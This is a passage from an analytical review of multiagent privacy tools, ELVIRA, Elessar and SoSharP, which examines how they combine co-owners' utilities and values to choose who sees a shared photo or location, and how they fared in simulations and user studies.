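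Distance also matters less in the example than the formula suggests. Alice knows G only through Bob. Her closeness to Bob and Bob's closeness to G are both 5, and the example adds them to get 10. Dividing by the distance of 2 only averages the two links, giving 5, so Alice gains as much from showing the photo to a friend of a friend as from showing it to Bob. A designer who wanted distant contacts to matter less would need to define closeness differently, for example as the closeness of the weakest link.

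### What an audience does for the user's values

ELVIRA also scores each audience on the user's values. It uses the four higher-order directions of Schwartz's theory instead of all ten values, and gives each a narrow meaning suited to a disagreement over a photo. Mosca and Such use these rules:

| Direction | Promoted by | Demoted by |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | a compromise that was nobody's first choice | adopting any one person's preference |
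| Conservation | the most private option | a more public option |
| Self-transcendence | adopting another person's preference | ignoring the others' preferences |
| Self-enhancement | getting one's own preference, or more utility | getting less utility |

In the example, Alice's policy promotes self-enhancement for her but demotes openness to change and self-transcendence. Bob's policy is the most restrictive and is what someone else wants, so adopting it promotes conservation and self-transcendence but demotes self-enhancement and openness to change. The compromise promotes self-enhancement, openness to change because nobody had asked for it, and conservation because it is stricter than Alice's choice.

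The agent uses Schwartz's questionnaire to learn how each user ranks the directions. It then applies the rank-weighted sum from the earlier concert example to get a value score, v, between −10 and +10.

These rules depend mostly on who proposed a policy, and hardly at all on what happens to people once the photo is visible. Alice could promote self-transcendence by adopting Bob's preference even if doing so harmed Charlie. Self-enhancement is an exception because it depends partly on utility, but utility then counts twice, once directly and once through the value score. The researchers present the rules as replaceable and suggest that a designer could use other values or link them to behaviour differently, but the recommendations depend heavily on this choice. A user who completes a well-tested questionnaire about their values might not recognise those values in the way ELVIRA applies them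 to a photo.

### Multiplying utility by values

Each agent multiplies its user's utility for an audience by the value score:

individual score = u × v.

The uploader's agent then adds up the individual scores. In the published example, ⟨2, 3⟩ gets a total of 31.5 and Alice's own choice, ⟨2, 2⟩, gets −35. No option has a higher total than ⟨2, 3⟩, so the agent recommends it.

Mosca and Such multiply the two numbers so that both have equal weight even though their ranges differ. This works when both are positive. If the agent measured closeness from 0 to 50 instead of 0 to 5 for everyone, all the scores would be ten times larger and their order would stay the same. If the agent added the two numbers instead, the same change would make utility far outweigh the values.

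The 2021 design simply multiplies the scores for values and personal benefit, so an audience that scores negatively on both gets a positive combined score. A later version of ELVIRA makes the combined score negative in that case.

| Utility | Value score | Score in 2021 | Score in the later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| −10 | −4 | 40 | −40 |
| 10 | −4 | −40 | −40 |
| 20 | −4 | −80 | −80 |

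The correction does not fix the problem in the last two rows. Both audiences are equally bad for the user's values, and the second is twice as beneficial, but the second gets the lower score. Whenever the value score is negative and utility is positive, extra utility lowers an audience's score. Similarly, when utility is negative, a higher value score lowers the product. For an audience with a utility of −10, raising the value score from 2 to 8 lowers the product from −20 to −80.

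When a value score is negative, the agent can count a benefit to the user as a reason against an option. Suppose Alice's value score for ⟨2, 3⟩ were −2. Her utility from the original photo is 16.5, so her combined score would be −33. If E and F also received a blurred copy, then with α = 0.9 her utility would rise to 17, but her combined score would fall to −34. The difference is small here, and Mosca and Such found that changing α and β made no significant difference to utilities, but utility can differ much more between two audiences. If every co-owner's value score were negative for the available options, ELVIRA could recommend an audience that gave all of them less utility than another and was no better for their values.

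A value score of zero is also a problem, because it removes the user's utility from the decision. This may happen in another of Mosca and Such's examples, where Dan ranks conservation first, then self-enhancement, openness to change and self-transcendence. The agent recommends the policy of Zoe, another co-owner, which is more private than Dan's and promotes his first and last directions. If it demotes the middle two, his value score is 4 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 0, and his individual score is zero however much he gains or loses from the audience.

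The people who appear in the photo also affect the balance between Alice's values and her personal benefit. Alice gains 9 from letting Bob and Charlie see a picture of themselves, under any option that includes them both. In a sum, this constant would not change which of those options wins. In a product, it adds nine times Alice's value score to each option's total, which gives her values more influence over the ranking.

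One remedy would be to convert both numbers to a scale from 0 to 1 before multiplying them. Neither more utility nor better value promotion could then lower a score. The designer would still have to decide what counts as 0 and 1 for each user, and that choice would affect how much weight each consideration had.

### Adding the scores of different people

ELVIRA adds up the co-owners' individual scores as if they were comparable, but utility grows with the number of contacts. It does not divide utility by the size of a user's network or by the highest utility the user could get, so someone with hundreds of contacts in the possible audiences can have much larger scores, positive or negative, than someone with a few dozen.

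Suppose Alice has a utility of 600 from an audience and a value score of 1. Bob has a utility of −60 and a value score of −8, and Charlie's score is zero. In the later version of ELVIRA, the total is 600 − 480 = 120, which beats the total of 90 from an audience that gives each of the three a score of 30. The first audience wins because Alice's network is larger, even though her values give her little stake in the result, while Bob loses utility and his values count strongly against it.

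The scores are also easy to manipulate because the uploader's agent cannot independently check the numbers it receives. If Charlie's agent reported a score of 1,000 for his own policy, that policy would almost certainly beat the compromise, which scored 31.5. Mosca and colleagues assume that this will not happen in ELVIRA. They rely on surveys in which most people in photo conflicts had no wish to harm anyone, and many uploaders said they would have liked to know about the others' objections in advance. They leave adversarial behaviour, such as revenge porn, to later work.

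Even people who mean no harm can exaggerate. A co-owner who feels strongly about a photo might overstate their objection, as people do in ordinary arguments. An uploader's agent could also add up the scores dishonestly, and the other agents would need to see all the scores to notice.

Exchanging only scores protects some information, because a co-owner's agent does not have to reveal its user's values or utility separately. The protection is incomplete because the uploader's agent compares the sums of everyone's value scores to break a tie between two audiences. In a photo of two people, it could subtract its own user's value score from the sum to find the other person's. It could then usually divide that person's individual score by their value score to recover their utility.

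### The argument for an offer

ELVIRA puts each option through a form of practical reasoning, based on Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon's work on arguments about what to do, rather than simply reporting the option with the highest total. The uploader's agent first lists the possible outcomes. In the example, Bob and Charlie can each accept or reject any of eight possible offers, which gives 32 outcomes. The agent discards the 24 in which at least one of them rejects the offer, since the conflict would continue.

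For each remaining option, the agent constructs an argument of the same form: it should offer this audience because the co-owners will accept it, it has a certain total score and it promotes certain values. The agent then tries to defeat the argument with three critical questions:

1. Does another audience have a higher total score?
2. Does another audience have at least the same total score and a higher sum of value scores?
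3. Would any co-owner reject the offer?

A "yes" to any of these questions defeats the argument. For Alice's own policy, ⟨2, 2⟩, the answer to all three is "yes", because every other audience has a total above −35 and does better on the group's values, and the agent expects both Bob and Charlie to refuse. The argument for ⟨2, 3⟩ stands because no audience scores above 31.5, none with that score does better on values, and the agent expects the co-owners to accept.

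The agent assumes that a co-owner will accept any audience that has either the highest individual score for that co-owner or the highest total for the group. An audience that passes the first question has the highest total, so the agent expects everyone to accept it, and the third question can never rule it out. The second question then only breaks ties. The procedure therefore picks the audience with the highest total or, if several share it, the one among them with the best value promotion.

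The reasoning is still useful as a record, because the agent can tell Alice that her own choice would have ignored the others' wishes and that a different audience would have served the group better. A separate study of ELVIRA's explanations compared ways of presenting such reasons. However, the agent cannot learn from the third question that Bob would refuse, which Alice would surely want to know before she makes an offer.

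### What the proofs cover

Mosca and Such prove four properties of the procedure. Soundness means the recommended audience is always optimal, and completeness means the agent finds an optimal audience if one exists and the agents cooperate. Anonymity means swapping the users' roles does not change the result. Neutrality means the order in which the agent considers the options does not matter.

The proof of soundness is that if a better audience existed, it would have produced a "yes" to one of the critical questions, and the agent would have dropped its recommendation. "Better" here refers to the scores and the expected acceptance based on them, so the proof doesn't show that the scores measure what is good for the users. An audience can be optimal in this sense even if it leaves everyone with less utility because their value scores are negative.

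The agent's recommendation is also only the best of the options it considers, which include just one compromise. In the researchers' simulations, the program drew this compromise at random from the policies between the co-owners' extremes. Alice, Bob and Charlie's preferences have distances from 1 to 3 and closeness values from 2 to 4. In whole numbers, these ranges allow six policies that none of them had proposed. The agent considered only ⟨2, 3⟩, but another, such as ⟨2, 4⟩, might have scored higher. A computer could score all six in almost no time.

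Anonymity holds because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. It guarantees that Alice gains no advantage from being the uploader, which is an improvement on current social networks. However, a large network or a tendency to exaggerate could still give one person more influence than others.

### Simulated conflicts

The researchers compared ELVIRA with three simpler ways of choosing an audience. One maximised the co-owners' total utility and another maximised their total value score. The third used the uploader's preference, as Facebook does.

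One set of tests used three portions of the real Facebook network, with 769, 1,446 and 4,039 users. For each portion, the program simulated 500 conflicts between three connected users. The links between users were real, but the program generated everything else at random, including closeness, preferred policies, appreciation and value rankings. The table shows the difference between ELVIRA and each alternative as a standardised effect size, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. A positive number means ELVIRA did better. The first figure in each cell is from 2021 and the second from a later run of the same test.

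| Alternative | Average utility | Average value score |
|---|---|---|
| Utility only | −0.40, −0.29 | +1.45, +1.09 |
| Values only | +0.36, +0.32 | −0.59, −0.38 |
| Uploader decides | +0.23, +0.35 | +1.58, +1.60 |

A method that maximises utility will have the highest utility, one that maximises value scores will have the highest value scores, and one that combines the two will usually fall somewhere between them, so the size of the differences is more informative than the ranking. ELVIRA had modestly lower utility than the utility-only method but much higher value scores. It also did better than the uploader's choice on both measures.

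ELVIRA compares less favourably with the value-only method. Its utility was higher by about a third of a standard deviation, and its value scores were lower by slightly more than that. Mosca and Such describe ELVIRA as the best trade-off of the four methods, but this depends on how much utility matters relative to values. Someone who cared mainly about values could reasonably prefer the value-only method.

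Further simulations, using artificial networks of 100 to 2,500 users and conflicts among two to ten people, all showed the same general pattern. As the number of co-owners grew, ELVIRA's utility came closer to the utility-only method's, and with ten co-owners one set of tests found no significant difference between the two.

Random preferences make the results less informative about real conflicts. Friends often have similar ideas about who should see a photo, and people who want privacy probably also tend to rank conservation highly. If utility and values usually agreed, the four methods would more often recommend the same audience, and combining them would matter less. The simulations also measure success with the same formulas that ELVIRA uses to choose an audience, so they cannot show whether users would like the results.

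### What participants accepted

A study with people tested this more directly. The researchers recruited 470 participants online and analysed the answers of the 335 who passed an attention check. They randomly assigned each participant to see recommendations from one of four methods: ELVIRA (85 participants), utility-only (82), value-only (85) or uploader-decides (83).

Each participant saw six photos with short descriptions and imagined being one of the people shown. The photos varied in sensitivity and in whether they showed colleagues, friends or family. For each photo, the participant chose whether to keep it private, share it with common friends, share it with friends of friends or make it public. They also said whether they would mind sharing it with more or fewer people. The program then invented two other co-owners with random preferences, made sure there was a conflict, and presented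 a recommendation. Participants rated from −2 to 2 how likely they would be to accept it and how likely they thought the others would be to do so.

| ELVIRA compared with | Participant would accept | Others would accept, in the participant's view |
|---|---|---|
| Utility only | 0.18 higher | 0.29 higher |
| Uploader decides | 0.25 higher | 0.30 higher |
| Values only | no significant difference | no significant difference |

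The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant but small. The uploader-decides method also had an advantage. The program picked the uploader at random from the three people in the photo, so in roughly a third of cases the participant would have been the uploader and got exactly what they had asked for.

The last row matters most for judging ELVIRA's design, because the value-only method leaves out utility. Overall, the study did not detect a benefit from combining utility with values rather than using values alone. ELVIRA got higher ratings in some subgroups, including participants over 40 and those who had been co-owners in a real conflict. This is weak evidence, because comparing enough subgroups will produce a few differences by chance. Some of the subgroups in which ELVIRA did better also changed as the study grew. When Mosca and Such first reported the study, with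 233 participants, ELVIRA did better than the value-only method among people less concerned about privacy. In the larger sample, the advantage was among people with a moderate awareness of privacy, and only for how they expected others to react.

Two features of the study make it hard to attribute even the clearer differences to ELVIRA's choice of audience. First, only the ELVIRA and value-only groups completed the 21-question survey about their values, which could have made them more willing to accommodate others. Second, only ELVIRA gave an explanation with each recommendation. The value-only method did about as well without explanations, so either they had little effect on acceptance or they made up for recommendations that people would otherwise have liked less. Showing the same explanations with all four methods would have separated these possibilities.

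The explanations matter even more for the satisfaction scores. After the six photos, participants rated their method's output on eight statements, such as that it gave enough detail about how the tool works. ELVIRA was the only method with a positive average on every statement. But the utility-only and value-only methods only reported the conflict and recommended a policy, so participants could hardly agree that the output told them how the tool worked. The scores therefore show that people preferred an explanation to none, but they are little evidence of whether ELVIRA chose a better audience.

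Participants also explained why they would accept or reject each recommendation, and the researchers sorted 1,945 of these answers into themes. People most often mentioned the photo itself and what might follow from sharing it. One thought a wedding photo could cause trouble between the bride and groom, and another thought a professional-looking picture might help someone get a job. Privacy was the second most common theme, and participants often raised it out of concern for children in the picture. Many answers also discussed what the other people in the photo would want. Others mentioned how flattering the photo was, or whether the recommendation matched the participant's own choice.

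ELVIRA has no direct information about the most common reason, the content of the photo. Its formulas use preferred policies, closeness and value rankings, so content affects the recommendation only if it has already influenced what the co-owners asked for. If neither Alice nor Bob has noticed that a document on the table behind Alice shows Bob's address, their preferences will not reflect it, so the recommendation will not either.

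The answers also suggest that ELVIRA changed how people thought about the decision. Participants in its group wrote more about fairness and respecting the wishes of the other people in the photo, while those in the other groups more often wondered whether those people had consented. The researchers treat this finding as exploratory. ELVIRA's wording could explain it, since its explanations mention compromise and making others happy. A few participants suggested cropping the others out or posting a different photo. ELVIRA's design includes blurred and cropped copies, but the study offered only the original photos.

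## Choosing an action that is fair to everyone affected

ELVIRA adds up the co-owners' scores, so a large benefit to one person can outweigh a serious loss to another. Elessar, the location-sharing framework from Ajmeri and colleagues, also factors in the size of the worst loss. It includes the values of the user's companions on the same terms as the user's own.

Ajmeri and colleagues consider obeying norms too weak a standard for ethical behaviour, because an action can comply with every norm and still be unfair to someone. Elessar therefore does not force its agents to comply. An agent considers norms and sanctions when it estimates how much each action would promote each value, and then compares the actions by those estimates. It may break a promise or a prohibition when norms conflict with each other or with people's values. This makes the agent flexible, but it could also break a promise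 just because its estimates for doing so are slightly better, and some limits should probably be firmer.

### Ranking options by their losses

Elessar compares actions with VIKOR, a method for choosing between options that are better in some respects and worse in others. *Compromise solution by MCDM methods* (Opricovic and Tzeng, 2004) describes VIKOR as an aid for planners whose criteria conflict and have different units. Elessar treats each value of each person as a separate criterion, so two people and four values (pleasure, privacy, recognition and security) make eight criteria.

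The agent needs a utility for each value under each option, and a weight for how much the person cares about that value. It then calculates the loss on each value:

loss = weight × (best utility − utility under this option) / (best utility − worst utility)

"Best" and "worst" refer to the options under consideration. The best option for a value has a loss of zero, and the worst has a loss equal to the value's full weight. If all the options are equally good for a value, they all have a loss of zero.

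Each option then gets two totals. S is the sum of all the losses, and R is the largest single loss. Ajmeri and colleagues use S to represent the welfare of the group, and R to represent the concern for the worst off in the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice. His maximin principle favours the arrangement under which the worst-off people do best. The agent combines the two totals as follows:

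Q = k × (S − lowest S) / (highest S − lowest S) + (1 − k) × (R − lowest R) / (highest R − lowest R)

The option with the lowest Q ranks first. The ranking depends only on the total loss if k is 1, and only on the largest single loss if k is 0. Opricovic and Tzeng compare a k above 0.5 to majority rule, a k of about 0.5 to consensus, and a lower k to a veto.

### Frank and Harold in Times Square

Ajmeri and colleagues apply the method to Frank's meeting with his uncle Harold in Times Square. The agent can share their location with everyone, with common friends or only with Frank's mother, Grace. Frank cares most about pleasure and recognition, while Harold cares most about privacy and has forbidden public sharing. The table shows the losses on the four values the choice affects.

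| | Weight | Everyone | Common friends | Grace only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's pleasure | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Frank's recognition | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Frank's security | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Harold's privacy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **S (total loss)** | | 4.5 | 6 | 5 |
| **R (largest loss)** | | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| **Q when k = 0.5** | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

Sharing with everyone causes the smallest total loss, but nearly all of it falls on Harold's privacy. Telling only Grace causes a slightly larger total loss, spread over three of Frank's values. With k at 0.5, the agent tells only Grace.

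The result depends on k. For these three options, Q is 1 − k for sharing with everyone, 1 for sharing with common friends and k/3 for telling only Grace. Sharing with everyone and telling only Grace tie when k is 0.75. Above that, sharing with everyone has the lowest Q, so the agent does it even though Harold has forbidden it. Ajmeri and colleagues assume k = 0.5 for this example and do not base it on what Frank or Harold wants.

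The utilities matter just as much. In the example, sharing with common friends harms Harold's privacy as much as sharing with the whole world, although he prohibits only public sharing. If sharing with common friends harmed his privacy half as much, his loss under that option would fall from 4 to 2. The option would then have an S of 4, the lowest of the three, and an R of 2, equal to that of telling only Grace. It would move from last place to first for every value of k, except that at k = 0 it would tie for first with telling only Grace.

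Even with the original numbers, "Grace only" may not win outright. In Elessar, the top option wins outright if its Q is lower than the runner-up's by at least some threshold, or if it is also the best on both S and R. Otherwise the agent may choose any option whose Q is within the threshold of the lowest. Opricovic and Tzeng set the threshold at 1/(number of options − 1), which is 0.5 here. The Q for "Grace only" is only 0.33 lower than the runner-up's, and the option is not the best on S, so with their threshold the agent could also choose to share with everyone. Ajmeri and colleagues let the threshold depend on the user's attitude to risk. In the original method, people look at the near-ties and may use them as a starting point for negotiation. An agent that acts alone has no such step, and picking freely between telling one person and telling everyone seems reckless.

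Removing an option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Without "common friends", the best available outcome for Frank's security is worse, so sharing with everyone no longer involves a loss on security. Its S falls to 4, while the S of "Grace only" stays at 5, and the two options then tie at k = 0.5. Whenever there are only two options and each is better on one of the totals, their Q values are 1 − k and k, so the size of the losses doesn't affect which one wins. Opricovic and Tzeng acknowledge that adding or removing options can change the ranking, and think this is logical if the ranking is a kind of competition. They note that fixed best and worst values would avoid the effect. Fixed values seem better for a sharing agent, because Harold's claim to privacy shouldn't depend on which other audiences the app offers.

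### Whether R protects the worst-off person

R is the largest loss on a single value, and the person who bears it may not be the one who loses most overall. Adding up each person's losses in Times Square gives a different result.

| | Everyone | Common friends | Grace only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's total loss | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Harold's total loss | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Larger of the two | 4 | 4 | 5 |

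If R were the largest loss to a whole person, sharing with everyone would have the lowest S and tie for the lowest R, so "Grace only" could not win at any k. Sharing with everyone also beats "Grace only" if the agent compares how well off people are instead of how much they lose. The weighted utilities in the example add up to 5 for Frank and 1.5 for Harold when everyone can see the location, but 0.5 for Frank and 7.5 for Harold when only Grace can. The worst-off person does better when the agent shares with everyone, so the agent's choice in the paper's example is the opposite of what maximin would recommend for these two people.

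Most people would probably still side with Harold, because he asked for privacy and Frank only misses some fun and attention. R can be defended on these grounds, as a guard against one severe loss that many small benefits would otherwise outweigh. This aim is reasonable, but it differs from helping the worst-off person, and it makes the result depend on how the designer divides up the values. Suppose a designer split Harold's privacy into "where I am" and "whom I am with", each with a weight of 2 and the same pattern of utilities. Nothing would have changed for Harold, but R, the largest single loss, would be 2 under every option, so the agent would share with everyone because that option has the lowest S.

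Rawls's own theory also concerns practices rather than particular actions. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) considers only the justice of social practices, meaning activities with rules that define people's roles, rights and duties. He says it would be a mistake to demand that each separate transaction be just in itself. His measure of who is worst off differs too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the people who choose principles of justice in his thought experiment care about their absolute level of "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income, whereas R compares what people get with the best they could have had. An app's default rules for sharing a companion's location are closer to a practice in Rawls's sense than one evening in Times Square is, so a designer who wanted to follow him might apply maximin to those defaults.

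In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi argues that maximin is a bad moral principle at any scale. One of his examples is a scarce life-saving drug, which maximin may direct to the sickest patient even if another would benefit far more. He quotes Rawls's reply that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", which does not apply to how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi responds that a health service faces the same choice with hundreds of thousands of patients, and asks at what number of people moral principles are supposed to change.

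The dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi leaves Elessar with a problem whoever is right. On Rawls's view, his principle does not cover individual decisions about who sees a location, and on Harsanyi's, it should not be the basis for such decisions at all. Elessar's designers could reply that they do not use pure maximin, since any k above zero makes the total loss count as well. But they would then have to justify the mixture by how well it works, and citing Rawls would add little support.

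### Comparing Frank's values with Harold's

Adding Frank's losses to Harold's makes sense only if a loss of 2 means about the same for both of them. Elessar's users rate their values on a fixed scale, which Ajmeri and colleagues call cardinal voting, but people may use the same scale differently. One person may give 4 to anything they mildly care about, while another saves it for emergencies.

In the example, Frank's weights add up to 6 and Harold's to 7, so Harold has slightly more influence. A designer could rescale the weights so that each person's add up to 1. "Grace only" would still win at k = 0.5, but the agent would switch to sharing with everyone at about k = 0.58 instead of k = 0.75. Rescaling stops people from gaining influence by rating everything highly, but it also gives someone who barely cares about the decision as much weight as someone who is frightened of being found.

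Dividing by the range of utilities causes a similar problem. Opricovic and Tzeng do it so that the result does not depend on whether a planner measures distance in metres or kilometres. When the utilities are people's, dividing by the range removes information about how much is at stake. In the example, Harold's privacy utility is 0 or 1.5, depending on the option. If it were 0 or 0.1, his loss would still be 4, because the loss from the worst available option always equals the full weight. The weight would have to reflect the stakes in each situation, which a general rating of how much Harold values privacy does not do.

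This choice changes which action is best for the group in the Times Square example. Under S, it is sharing with everyone. Without the division, the weighted utilities add up to 6.5 for sharing with everyone, 5 for common friends and 8 for Grace only, so "Grace only" has the highest total welfare and R isn't needed to select it.

Rawls had criticised a related procedure, which makes people's utilities comparable by treating everyone's highest possible utility as equal and everyone's lowest as equal. Harsanyi agrees that this procedure requires arbitrary moral assumptions, but defends comparisons between people in general. He thinks a fair judge should imagine being in another person's position with that person's tastes. To decide whether a diet rich in fish is fair to the students in a dormitory, the judge has to ask how much the students like fish, not how much the judge likes it. Harsanyi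 accepts that such comparisons are often wrong, but says people cannot avoid making them, for example when they decide which friend needs their time most.

Frank's agent would need to know a lot about Harold to make this comparison. It may have years of data about Frank but only one instruction from his uncle. It could ask Harold's agent, but that agent would have a reason to exaggerate. With a privacy weight of 1, Harold would not get the outcome he wants, since sharing with everyone would be best on both S and R. At k = 0.5, he would get it with any weight above 3. Ajmeri and colleagues recognise that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones, and suggest sanctions and something like guilt as topics for future research.

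### Simulated societies

Ajmeri and colleagues tested Elessar in a simulation based on their survey of 58 students, 81% of them men. The students answered questions about their attitude to privacy and chose who they would share their location with in each of eight situations, such as being in a library, in a hurricane or in a bar they had entered with a fake ID. They chose again after reading which values sharing their location would promote or demote.

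The simulated society had 580 agents, each with the preferences of one student. At every step, the agents moved to random places, met others and decided who could see their location. The researchers ran the simulation three times, for 2,000 steps each, and compared Elessar with three simpler strategies: following only the user's preferences, choosing the most restrictive audience and taking a majority vote. They measured each person's experience as a weighted sum of utilities. Fairness is 1 divided by the gap between the best-off and worst-off users over a period of time, so a higher number is better.

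| Strategy | Mean experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| User's preferences only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive audience | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Majority vote | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Elessar's mean is only about 2% higher than majority vote's, but its worst experience is about half as bad. Choosing the most restrictive audience did worst on every measure in the table, probably because hiding a location can also harm people. For example, one student wanted everyone to know their location during a hurricane.

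The researchers also simulated societies in which most people were cautious about privacy, decided case by case or were casual about it. In all three, Elessar had the highest fairness, and its worst-off user fared better than under the other methods. In the casual society, majority vote had a slightly higher mean experience than Elessar (1.387 against 1.383) but a lower worst experience (−0.921 against −0.667). Protecting the worst off therefore barely lowered the group's average experience, at least in this simulation.

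These results show that the method does roughly what its designers intended, even though R uses single values. They are weaker evidence about whether people would be happier with it. Ajmeri and colleagues set the utilities themselves, assuming that a student is happiest with the audience they chose in the survey and less happy the further the agent departs from it. For one student at a conference with co-workers, telling no one is worth 1 for privacy and telling companions is worth 0.5. A real person might not mind the difference, or might be furious. As in ELVIRA's simulations, the method also optimises much of what the researchers then measure. The differences are statistically significant, but running a simulation for longer can make almost any consistent difference significant.

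The comparison also lacks two obvious alternatives, S alone and R alone. The researchers describe majority vote as a form of utility maximisation, but a vote ignores how strongly people feel, so three people with a mild preference can outvote one with a desperate need. A strategy that maximised total utility at each step would by definition have had the highest mean. Comparing Elessar with that strategy would have shown how much average welfare Elessar gives up to protect the worst off, which someone choosing k needs to know.

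### Later work and evidence from people

Ajmeri's group has since applied maximin to whole individuals, but in a setting very different from location sharing. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, simulate four agents that gather berries, eat them or throw them to each other. In one version only tall agents can reach the berries in trees, and in another some agents have more productive plots. Each agent learns by trial and error from rewards. It gets an extra 0.4 when its action improves the well-being of the worst-off agent, and loses 0.4 when it could have done so but didn't.

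The worst-off agent fared better in societies of these agents than in societies of agents without the extra reward, and the societies also did better overall and survived longer. The comparison was fairly careful, because the other agents also got a reward for throwing berries, and the researchers lowered some of the ethical agents' other rewards to offset the extra one. But well-being in the simulation is the time an agent has left to live, given its health and its berries, and every agent can see every other agent's well-being. The agents therefore don't have to make the comparison that is hardest for Frank's agent, between one person's fun and another's privacy.

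S and R are the two extremes of a family of measures with a parameter p. At p = 1 every loss counts in proportion to its size, and as p grows the largest loss dominates. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, use such a parameter to combine many people's value systems into one, with versions ranging from utilitarian to egalitarian. When they applied this to data from the European Values Study, a large survey, the consensus values differed depending on the principle. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, propose that agents learn from several principles at once, since any single one can give unintuitive results, but note that the principles may then conflict. Both approaches still require someone to make the ethical choice that k represents in Elessar.

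None of this tests a maximin agent with people affected by its decisions. The closest the Elessar researchers came was an earlier study by Ajmeri and colleagues, in which 33 computer science students, rather than an agent, chose whom to share their location with, either with or without information about the values at stake.

Some evidence suggests that people like the principle itself. Neuroscience News reports an experiment by Woo-Young Ahn and colleagues in which 52 volunteers in South Korea decided who should have to put a hand in ice water. They tended to prioritize the worst-off person over reducing the total harm. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* describes a study of principles for AI systems. Participants who did not know their own position in advance were more likely to choose a principle that helps the worse off and to stand by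 their choice later.

People who install a sharing agent do know their position, because they will be its user. Frank may agree that agents should protect whoever has most to lose but still uninstall one that hides his trip to Times Square from his friends. A study could test this by showing people the same decisions twice, once as the agent's user and once as the companion, with different values of k.

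## How agents reach a shared policy by learning and negotiation

ELVIRA and Elessar apply a fixed formula to numbers that describe everyone's interests. Other agents use examples to learn who people think should see a group photo, or exchange offers and arguments with the other co-owners' agents until they agree.

### Learning from outsiders' judgements

For *Sharing Policies in Multiuser Privacy Scenarios* (2016), Fogues, Murukannaiah and colleagues collected examples of sharing decisions from 988 people online. Each participant saw five group photos with short descriptions and decided whether everyone, the group's common friends or only the group should see each one. One photo showed three friends, Mark, Alex and John, on a boat in Ibiza during Mark's bachelor party. Participants first decided from the photo and description alone. They decided again after learning that Mark wanted to keep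 it within the group, Alex wanted to show it to common friends and John wanted to show it to everyone. They decided a third time after reading each friend's argument, such as Mark's worry that people would get the wrong idea about the women at the party. Different combinations of photos, preferences and arguments produced 2,160 scenarios.

The researchers trained a model to predict these decisions, using as context how sensitive and how positive the participant found the photo and whether it showed friends, family or colleagues.

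| Information available | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 54.6% | 37.5% |
| Context and preferences | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| Context, preferences and arguments | 61.4% | 44.7% |

Fogues and colleagues conclude that preferences and arguments both improve prediction, but the participants' answers also became easier to guess as the share who chose "everyone" fell from 26.5% to 16.1%. The model's lead over always guessing the most common answer stayed at about 17 percentage points throughout. The stronger reasons for collecting arguments are that participants said they felt more confident when they knew them, and that a warning about bad consequences, used to support keeping a photo within the group, affected their decisions more than any other type of argument.

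The strictest preference in the group also had more influence than the majority's. Outsiders seem to give extra weight to a person who objects, which a simple vote would not do. But the two or three outsiders who judged each scenario were unanimous in only 63% of scenarios, so in the rest any single recommendation would have contradicted at least one of them.

Fogues, Murukannaiah and colleagues, in *SoSharP*, used this approach to design an agent that asks its user for as little as possible. It works in up to three rounds:

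1. The agent uses information that the social network already has, such as the users' ages and relationships, and recommends an audience to each co-owner separately.
2. If the co-owners do not all choose the same audience, it takes their preferences into account and makes new individual recommendations.
3. If they still disagree, it recommends one audience to the whole group. This takes effect only if everyone accepts it, and otherwise they have to sort it out themselves.

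SoSharP can make a recommendation even without some of the context, such as how sensitive the photo is. It starts with a model trained on survey answers, then adds each group's final decision to its training data to adapt to its users. In tests on survey answers, it was more accurate than always following the majority or the strictest preference. It was almost always right in 71 of the 510 test cases, but these were easy cases where all three people had chosen the same audience.

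These tests don't show whether real co-owners would accept a recommendation, because nobody in them could respond to one. SoSharP also learns from final decisions, so if Bob gives in to avoid an argument with Alice, it will treat the result as a good outcome and recommend it again. Finally, SoSharP considers only the people in the photo. Fogues and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want Alice to know that he went to a party. Alice already knows that he spent that evening with Charlie, so if Charlie posts a photo from the party, she can work out where Bob was even though he isn't in it.

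### Exchanging offers

A recommender predicts what people would typically decide, while negotiating agents look for a policy that the particular users involved will accept. Mosca, Such and McBurney's *Value-driven Collaborative Privacy Decision Making* describes a negotiation in which each user's values determine how much their agent concedes. As in ELVIRA, a policy sets a maximum network distance and a minimum closeness. In the paper's example, the uploader wants ⟨5, 8⟩ and the co-owner wants ⟨1, 1⟩, which covers all direct contacts and nobody else.

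Each value favours a particular policy. Power favours the user's own latest position, and benevolence favours the other person's. Security favours the strictest combination of the two, and tradition favours what most people would choose for similar content, which is ⟨2, 6⟩ here. To prepare an offer, the agent works up from the user's least important value, at each step averaging its proposal so far with the policy that the next value favours. The user's top value therefore has about half the influence. The agent rounds to whole numbers, towards the other person's position for benevolence and towards its own user's for the other values.

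The uploader's agent opens with ⟨5, 8⟩. The co-owner ranks benevolence first, then tradition, security and power, so the co-owner's agent calculates its reply as follows.

| Value, from least to most important | Policy it favours | Proposal so far |
|---|---|---|
| Power | ⟨1, 1⟩ | ⟨1, 1⟩ |
| Security | ⟨1, 8⟩ | ⟨1, 4⟩ |
| Tradition | ⟨2, 6⟩ | ⟨1, 5⟩ |
| Benevolence | ⟨5, 8⟩ | ⟨3, 7⟩ |

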